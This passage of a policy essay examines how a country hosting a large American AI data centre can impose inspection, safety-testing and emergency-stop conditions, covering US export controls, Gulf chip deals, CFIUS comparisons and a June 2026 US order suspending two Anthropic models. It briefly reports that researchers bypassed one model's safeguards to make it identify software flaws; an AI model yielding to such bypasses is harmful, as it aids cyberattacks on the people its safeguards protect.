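- how much compute each use of the site requires
- how it will keep prohibited suppliers and technology out.

Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State assess the application and put any conditions in a letter. The conditions might bar people who work for certain foreign organisations, limit how much computing power those organisations can rent, or require visits by American officials. The public list gives the name and location of each approved data centre and the items it can receive, but has no column for conditions.

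Every six months the operator must report its stock of chips, how it is using them, who its customers are, and what they use the site for. The report would be very useful to the host of the 300-megawatt site, which could require a copy.

American officials also consider whether the host government has given assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. The host government has to approach the Commerce and State departments to give these assurances.

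### The Emirati and Saudi agreements

In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centres, including a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House's summary at the time, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, prevent the diversion of American technology, and match its investment at home with investment in American data centres. The UAE has since reaffirmed the investment promise, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). That promise has little to do with security and resembles Nippon Steel's promise to invest in US Steel.

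In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. That is less than a quarter of the number at the 300-megawatt site.

The UAE got much better terms in July 2026. The rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets three groups receive advanced chips there without a licence: Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries. The eight are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anyone else must get a licence or apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.

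G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they haven't "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. The rule doesn't specify what becoming a US company would involve. The United States is encouraging these two Emirati companies to become American, whereas France's SecNumCloud limits American shareholdings to keep control in Europe.

The rule refers to the May 2025 framework but does not give its terms, and it lists no security duties specific to the approved companies' AI chips. Outsiders can therefore see which companies may receive the chips but not most of what those companies promised in return.

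Saudi Arabia didn't get a similar exemption in the July rule, but its data centres are still growing. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's expansion are for an unnamed American customer. At two kilowatts per chip, the expansion would hold about 42,000 chips. Both Gulf countries also depend on Nvidia. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) warned in November that turmoil at the company could complicate their plans.

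### Renting chips remotely

For years, Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad on chips that required a licence to ship to China. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of this gap. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

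Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold. If the 300-megawatt site used H100s, 760 would be about half a per cent of its chips.

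Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that linked data centres count as one, and that a later change of customers can trigger the rule. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would matter to an operator that plans to buy new chips every few years.

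The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. It exempts purchases by companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, although the exporter must report them. The exemption could cause problems for a host that favours the French model. An American hyperscaler could use it to import chips into Malaysia, but a Malaysian company that took over the site would probably need a licence.

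BIS generally doesn't enforce a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Britain, Japan, Korea or Canada. Of the conditions described here, the limit on Chinese customers, which applies worldwide, is mainly the one that concerns them. Still, Washington added the five countries with immediate effect and invited comments afterwards, so it can end an exemption quickly.

### Comparison with a CFIUS agreement

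Many of the duties also appear in CFIUS agreements: limits on who can enter, a security plan, regular reports and prompt notice of important changes. The main differences are in what the company receives and how the government enforces the terms.

| | CFIUS agreement | Approval under the data centre programme |
|---|---|---|
| What does the company get? | Permission to invest in an American business | American chips without a licence for each order |
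| Who inspects? | American officials and outside monitors | American officials, on the host's territory |
| Does the government choose people inside the company? | Sometimes | The rule doesn't mention it |
| What can a breach cost? | A fine of up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is higher | Loss of the approval, plus fines under export law |

American export law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a transaction, so a violation involving all $4.5 billion of chips at the 300-megawatt site could in theory bring a $9 billion fine. The threat of losing the approval is probably more useful. Chips already on the site would keep running, but the operator couldn't easily add more chips or replace the old ones as they aged.

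These conditions mainly guard against theft and diversion, in which chips or computing power reach someone the US government wants to exclude. They contain almost nothing about safety. The 2024 rule warns that advanced models could make it easier to develop cyberweapons and biological weapons, but it addresses this by controlling who gets the computing power. The phrase "safe and secure use" comes closest to a safety condition, but the rule doesn't define it or require anyone to test a model. An approved American developer could train a dangerous model at the site, release it without testing and still comply with every published condition. The host would have to add the dosing test.

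### When the host's inspectors need American permission

Tests and inspections added by the host could conflict with the supplier's rules. For example, the host's inspectors might suspect that someone has tampered with a server at the 300-megawatt site and want to take it to a government laboratory. Under the data centre programme, the operator can move chips within the country only to another of its own approved locations. Moving the server to the laboratory would need separate US permission, and the inspectors might have to leave it where it is.

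American conditions could also limit whom the host sends. If Washington barred employees of certain organisations, the operator might have to turn away a specialist whom the host had borrowed from a university on an American restricted list. HCSEC's inspectors had a similar problem when American sanctions limited what Huawei could send them. The host's measuring equipment might also come from a supplier that Washington prohibits.

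The operator must tell BIS who its customers are, but the host country might want to keep its hospitals' use of AI confidential. When an operator applies, the 2024 rule makes an exception for information it is legally barred from disclosing, so a clear confidentiality law should help. But if the host shields every customer, American officials may refuse to approve the site.

The rules on model weights are less clear. The November rule removed an export classification for weights, which the Biden administration had created and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Its removal makes it easier for a host to examine a model, but the Commerce Department used other export powers against two Anthropic models in June 2026.

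The host can best resolve these conflicts when Washington asks for assurances, because Washington has less reason to negotiate once the chips have arrived. The host could offer access for American inspectors in exchange for written permission for its own team to enter the site, freeze servers and send suspect parts to a named laboratory. The two teams could also make some visits together.

### American worries about hosts

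Many of the powers that a host country would want look like risks from the US perspective. Transformer's article noted that a country that hosts compute gains influence over safety regulation, copyright and who can use the chips. One of its sources, the researcher Konstantin Pilz, thought the United States would be less able to ensure responsible use as more compute moved abroad.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), part of a think-tank project with funding from Google.org, sets out four concerns. Foreign intelligence services or insiders could steal model weights. A host could use its laws to make a company disclose data or "alter operations", and even close allies' laws may not match American interests. If the United States came to rely on data centres abroad, hosts could exploit that dependence in a diplomatic dispute, and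 moving the centres would be expensive. Finally, someone could attack the buildings. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, and no agreement with a host can rule out another attack.

The 72-hour stop proposed for the 300-megawatt site is a clear example of a power to alter operations. Brookings asks which kinds of work could go to which countries under what conditions, and doesn't conclude that such powers make foreign hosting unacceptable. A host might reassure Washington by exempting American government work at the site from the stop.

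The worry about depending on a host country is most convincing for a very large campus. A developer could probably replace 300 megawatts elsewhere, though it might take months, but replacing five gigawatts would be much harder. The host also depends on the United States, because it needs a steady supply of American chips to keep the site competitive, and it could lose access to the next generation of chips if it used its leverage even once.

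### Digital embassies

Some countries are considering "digital embassies", which would limit the host country's power to inspect a foreign data centre. The host gives up some of its jurisdiction over the data centre, much as it does over an embassy building. Estonia keeps backup copies of important state records in Luxembourg under a treaty signed in 2017, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter the protected area without Estonia's consent.

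Saudi Arabia proposed to apply the idea to AI in its draft Global AI Hub Law, which it published for consultation in April 2025. The draft describes three arrangements. In a "private hub", a foreign government would have a data centre for its own use, under its own law. In an "extended hub", a company would run the centre under the law of a foreign country that has an agreement with Saudi Arabia. In a "virtual hub", a provider in Saudi Arabia would serve foreign customers, and the law of a chosen foreign country would govern their content.

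A digital embassy would ease American worries about local courts and demands for data, which could help a host attract a developer. It would not protect the site from drones, and the foreign government would still depend on the host for electricity. The host could also lose much of its control over the site. If the whole 300-megawatt site came under American law, the host's forty inspectors might need an invitation to enter, and the host might have no legal way to stop a training run short of cutting the power.

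The host can offer less than that, because Estonia's arrangement protects records without requiring Luxembourg to exempt a commercial AI service from its laws. The treaty for the 300-megawatt site could protect the files of foreign customers, including governments, and leave the chips, the training runs and any service sold to local hospitals under the host's law. Inspectors can count chips, check a hash and run the dosing test without opening those files.

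## Imposing conditions on companies from an ally

Chinese companies faced the harshest terms in the earlier cases. The developer and the hyperscaler at the 300-megawatt site are American, and the host country may well be a US military ally, such as Japan, Korea, Canada or the UK. If the host wants to vet these companies' staff, inspect their models and stop their work in an emergency, it needs a reason that doesn't depend on treating them as enemies.

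The argument for imposing conditions anyway has three premises:

1. The United States imposes similar conditions on companies from allied countries.
2. Depending on a foreign company is risky even if nobody is hostile.
3. An ally's government can cut off access to AI models.

All three are fairly convincing. They show that the host has good reasons to ask for conditions, but they don't show that it could get them.

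### How the United States treats allied investors

Japanese investors filed 23 notices with CFIUS in 2025 and Canadian investors filed 15, compared with 33 from Chinese investors, according to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress*. These counts include refilings. The committee adopted mitigation measures for only about 12 per cent of all notices, so most of the Japanese and Canadian ones probably led to none.

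Individual cases show that the United States imposes conditions on companies from allied countries. Japan's Nippon Steel had to accept a golden share, and CFIUS imposed its largest fine on T-Mobile, whose parent is German. According to CFIUS, American officials also encourage partner countries to set up their own systems for screening investors, and in 2025 they secured commitments on investment security in some trade agreements for the first time.

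Washington could reply that CFIUS examines companies that buy American businesses, whereas the hyperscaler is building something new, but Team Telecom attaches conditions to licences even when nobody is buying anything. The US government also tries to speed up reviews for investors it trusts. Under a pilot scheme that began in 2025, investors from allied countries can give CFIUS detailed information before they have a deal to file. A host could offer American hyperscalers the same option.

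### American companies in other countries' data centres

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the investment. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the American shares were 27 per cent of projects and 56 per cent of investment. Domestic operators, excluding Chinese ones, accounted for 19 per cent of the AI investment.

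These are rough estimates. The researchers couldn't identify the operator for 36 per cent of the total investment, so the true American share of their sample could be from 48 to 84 per cent. They used investment as a stand-in for computing power, and their data end in the third quarter of 2024. They also began by searching for each country's "sovereign compute projects", so they may have missed some purely commercial sites.

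The operator's nationality matters because a government can claim authority over its own companies abroad, as well as over buildings on its territory. Richardson and colleagues see this as an opportunity for the US government, which could use American operators to enforce rules on chips that have already left the country. For the host country, it means the hyperscaler may receive conflicting orders from two governments.

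Dependence can hurt the host even if the US government does nothing. The developer could raise its prices or give scarce chips to customers who pay more. It could also run out of money, because frontier developers rely heavily on investors' continued confidence, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce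 Department. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe it as the first US use of export controls on an AI model rather than on chips.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The directive was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic has an interest in defending its product, but it adds that government testers also considered the safeguards very strong.

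The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on wider access to Mythos for foreign partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports, based on a letter from the commerce secretary seen by Reuters, that the company had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. These terms look much like a mitigation agreement, except that the government made them with a domestic company.

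The directive made no exception for allies. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, but lost it within days of receiving an offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski add that customers usually had no contractual remedy, because the company was obeying the law.

If Fable had been running at the 300-megawatt site, local hospitals would have lost it too. The order depended on who the users were, so having the chips nearby would not have protected the hospitals. But the order didn't affect Anthropic's other models, so the fallback model proposed for the 72-hour stop would have helped here too. A promise of uninterrupted supply would be much less useful, because the developer couldn't have kept it without breaking American law.

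### Does the host have enough bargaining power?

If negotiations fail, the host country probably loses more than the frontier developer. The developer can put its next data centre in any of a dozen countries, but the host may have nowhere else to get the best models.

A host country can best appeal to these companies by getting data centres running quickly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over twelve years. In the model, a one-year delay at a US site costs about $550 million, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. The paper estimates that going from project approval to running chips takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in the UK, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

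If that loss grows in proportion to size, getting the 300-megawatt site running a year sooner would be worth about $1.65 billion to the companies. The forty inspectors would cost $120 million over the same twelve years. A host with spare power can therefore ask for quite a lot, while one with long grid queues can't, because it can't offer an earlier start. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, and figures for an American site may not fit another country, but the benefit would exceed the cost of the inspectors even if the estimate were several times too high.

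The host could also threaten to buy its AI from someone else. CEPA, a think tank that focuses on Europe, says that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, and points to cheap Chinese open-weight models. This threat is fairly credible for routine office work but weaker for the most demanding uses, because open-weight models still trail the best American ones and a security ministry may not want to depend on China either.

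The United States has its own reason to reassure allies, since American AI developers would lose customers if allies built their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. But a single host would gain little leverage from threatening to do the same with AI, because building a rival to the frontier developers would cost far more than most middle powers can afford.

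### Could Washington retaliate?

The US government has punished allies for digital rules before. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August he threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the United States.

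Technology agreements are vulnerable too. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers, thought the UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal pointed in the right direction, but it has stalled. The White House asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. The request wasn't retaliation for a British rule, but it showed that Washington could interrupt another country's safety testing without changing any law. The Straits Times describes the October reversal as a sign of a softer stance.

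Treating every company equally only partly protects a rule from complaints of discrimination. Canada's tax didn't name American companies, but they would have paid most of it. The dosing test is easier to defend because it raises no revenue and the US government itself tests models before release. American officials might still call the test discriminatory, but that would be awkward when they support testing at home.

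The host should worry most about the threat to restrict chip exports. Besides getting written American consent for its inspectors, it could adopt its conditions together with other hosts, so that Washington can't easily single it out. This would reduce the risk but not remove it. A country that sells most of its exports to the United States might reasonably settle for weaker terms.

### The Huawei comparison

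Conditions designed for Huawei could offend an ally. If the host required the developer to get security clearances for its engineers and to let officials choose its directors, American politicians would probably take it as an accusation. The host might then lose goodwill that it needs for defence or intelligence cooperation.

Resentment of the June directive is a poor reason for a host to impose conditions, even if the directive had already damaged relations between the allies. Andrea Renda, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset" about their different treatment, and Newsday (2026) reports that the dispute fuelled distrust of American dominance in Europe. Basing the conditions on that resentment would make them look like revenge, and they would be just as useful if the directive had never happened.

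The host can choose terms that don't imply bad faith. HCSEC mostly found poor engineering, and a developer can accept that its engineers make mistakes without admitting that it spies for anyone. Britain attaches conditions to investments by British companies as well as American ones. At the G7 summit in June, Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, asked for access to American models, arguing that both sides "use each other's trusted technology" (The National (2026)). A host could similarly defend its inspections as a way to build trust, since hospitals are more likely to buy a model that local inspectors have tested.

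### Duplicate American oversight

Anthropic has promised the US government early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and computing power for government research. If a dozen host governments demanded the same, Anthropic's engineers would spend much of their time repeating tests, and more outsiders would handle unprotected models.

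A host with few specialists would probably do a worse job of testing for cyberattack and weapons risks than the American testers, so it should accept their results if it can see them. However, those testers mainly look for threats to American national security and are unlikely to check whether a hospital in another country gets the right drug doses. The host also needs a plan in case Washington won't share its results. It could keep a small team that repeats a sample of the American tests, partly to stay in practice.

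### Trading compute for access

Leicht proposes that middle powers use data centres to secure a reliable supply of AI. He argues that they can't build frontier models themselves, and that ordinary subscriptions are too fragile because young companies keep changing their prices and products. Instead, governments should sign long-term agreements with developers, built around local data centres. These would guarantee AI services for the government and set terms for the developers' contracts with local businesses. He describes three risks that such agreements should address:

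| Risk | What could happen | Leicht's main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Being overcharged | The developer raises prices or supplies a weaker version | Data centres and software that can switch to another developer's models |
| Being squeezed | The developer needs the chips for training or other customers | Several suppliers in different places, and more chips at home |
| Being cut off | The exporting country ends access | Secure local data centres for critical uses, and a weaker model from an ally in reserve |

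The proposal is sensible for ordinary commercial risks, because a contract can bind a developer on price or capacity. It is weaker against a cut-off, and Leicht concedes that nobody can avoid that risk entirely. A guarantee signed only by Anthropic would have failed on 12 June. The US government would need to sign as well, and even then a later administration could go back on it.

Supplying a weaker version may become government policy as well as a sales tactic. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that the June directive points towards a system that gives different countries different versions of the same American model. A matching hash wouldn't reveal that the model was weaker, because the inspectors would have tested the weaker version too. The host could ask the developer to disclose any differences from the version it sells to American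 customers.

The three risks Leicht describes all concern supply, so they leave out the harm a model could do while working exactly as its developer intended. A host that uses its bargaining power to secure guaranteed access may have none left to negotiate for safety.

In money terms, reserving chips for local customers is a bigger demand than inspection. Suppose the host asked the developer to reserve a tenth of the site's chips. Under the earlier assumptions, those 15,000 chips lose about $90 million in value each year, nine times the cost of the inspectors. The host could pay for the reserved chips and keep its bargaining power for other things, but it can't simply buy the right to inspect.

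Developers are likely to care more about control and precedent than about the inspectors' salaries. Some of the host's demands also conflict, since it would ask the developer never to interrupt the service while reserving its own power to interrupt it for 72 hours. The fallback model makes these demands compatible.

The bigger difficulty is that the host has to renew its access with every new model. A developer that dislikes the dosing test could offer its next model on better terms if the host dropped the test, and a government worried about falling behind might agree. The host can make this harder by putting its safety terms in the site's operating permit or in general law, and leaving only price, capacity and continuity in the access agreement. The officials negotiating access to the next model would then have no authority to trade the test away.

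### Four milder arrangements

A host that can't get a full mitigation agreement, or doesn't want one with an ally, has several milder options. Each suits different terms among those described in the earlier sections.

| Arrangement | Terms it could carry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal agreement between governments | Incident reports, inspectors' access to headquarters, permission to remove suspect parts, a spare key to the weights | A later government can abandon it |
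| Shared inspection with US bodies | Chip counts, hash checks, cyber and weapons tests | Washington can stop cooperating |
| One rule for all large operators | The dosing test, staff vetting, incident reports, fines, the 72-hour stop | It may look aimed at Americans if they run all the large sites |
| Voluntary access | Early model tests and informal warnings | The developer can end it at any time |

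#### Reciprocal agreements

In a reciprocal agreement, each government would accept the same duties towards the other. The US government could allow the host's inspectors into the developer's headquarters, and the host could give American inspectors access to the site. Each could also promise to pass on reports of stolen weights. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend related measures among democracies, including faster approval for each other's investments and common standards for reporting incidents.

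A middle power cannot easily offer exact reciprocity, because it has no frontier developer for the United States to inspect. It would have to offer something else, such as a fast grid connection or reliable supplies of chipmaking equipment.

The security terms already have some diplomatic basis. In November 2026 the United States, Japan, Korea, Britain, Australia and several other countries signed a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology from theft and illegal transfer. An American official said the signatories had agreed to treat the security of the technology and its infrastructure as a shared responsibility (박 2026, *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*). The signatories plan to set up working groups, which would be a suitable place for a host to propose common rules for guarding model weights, but not the dosing test.

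A "trusted partners" scheme would be less reciprocal. In June, G7 delegates discussed a scheme that would exempt certain countries or companies from the American ban, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that the leaders' joint statement promised closer coordination on the risks of advanced AI, but the scheme was still under discussion. If Washington chose the members, it could also remove them. A programme of the same name already gives some companies early access to models, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that even American businesses struggle to understand it.

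#### Shared inspection

British and American testers have shown they can work together quickly. They published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed a simulated attack on a company's network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Such specific results are useful to a host, and two governments can produce them together without each building its own test.

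But the US government had little reason to protect a Chinese company. A joint team examining an American model might disagree about what to publish or whether a flaw was serious enough to delay a release. The agreement should therefore let each side draw its own conclusions from the shared results, and let the host continue alone with the tests it considers most important.

#### One rule for all large operators

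The host could avoid much of the Huawei problem with a general rule that sets the same conditions for every company that runs a large AI data centre or offers a model to hospitals. The rule would apply to a local company running a Chinese open-weight model as well as to the American developer. It could also carry penalties, which a voluntary arrangement can't.

The host should leave out any condition that depends on nationality. For example, it could require background checks for everyone who handles model weights without requiring those people to be its own citizens.

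#### Voluntary access

Voluntary access, as in the British and American testing agreements, is the easiest arrangement to start, because no one has to settle who has jurisdiction. A host could use it to train its inspectors while parliament debated a law. But the hospitals shouldn't have to rely on it, because a developer in a hurry could skip the dosing test without breaking any rule.

None of the four is well suited to securing the board observer or a veto over the developer's next training run. Those terms involve the host in one company's decisions, so the host would have to bargain for them separately. They are probably the first terms to give up when the developer is from an ally.
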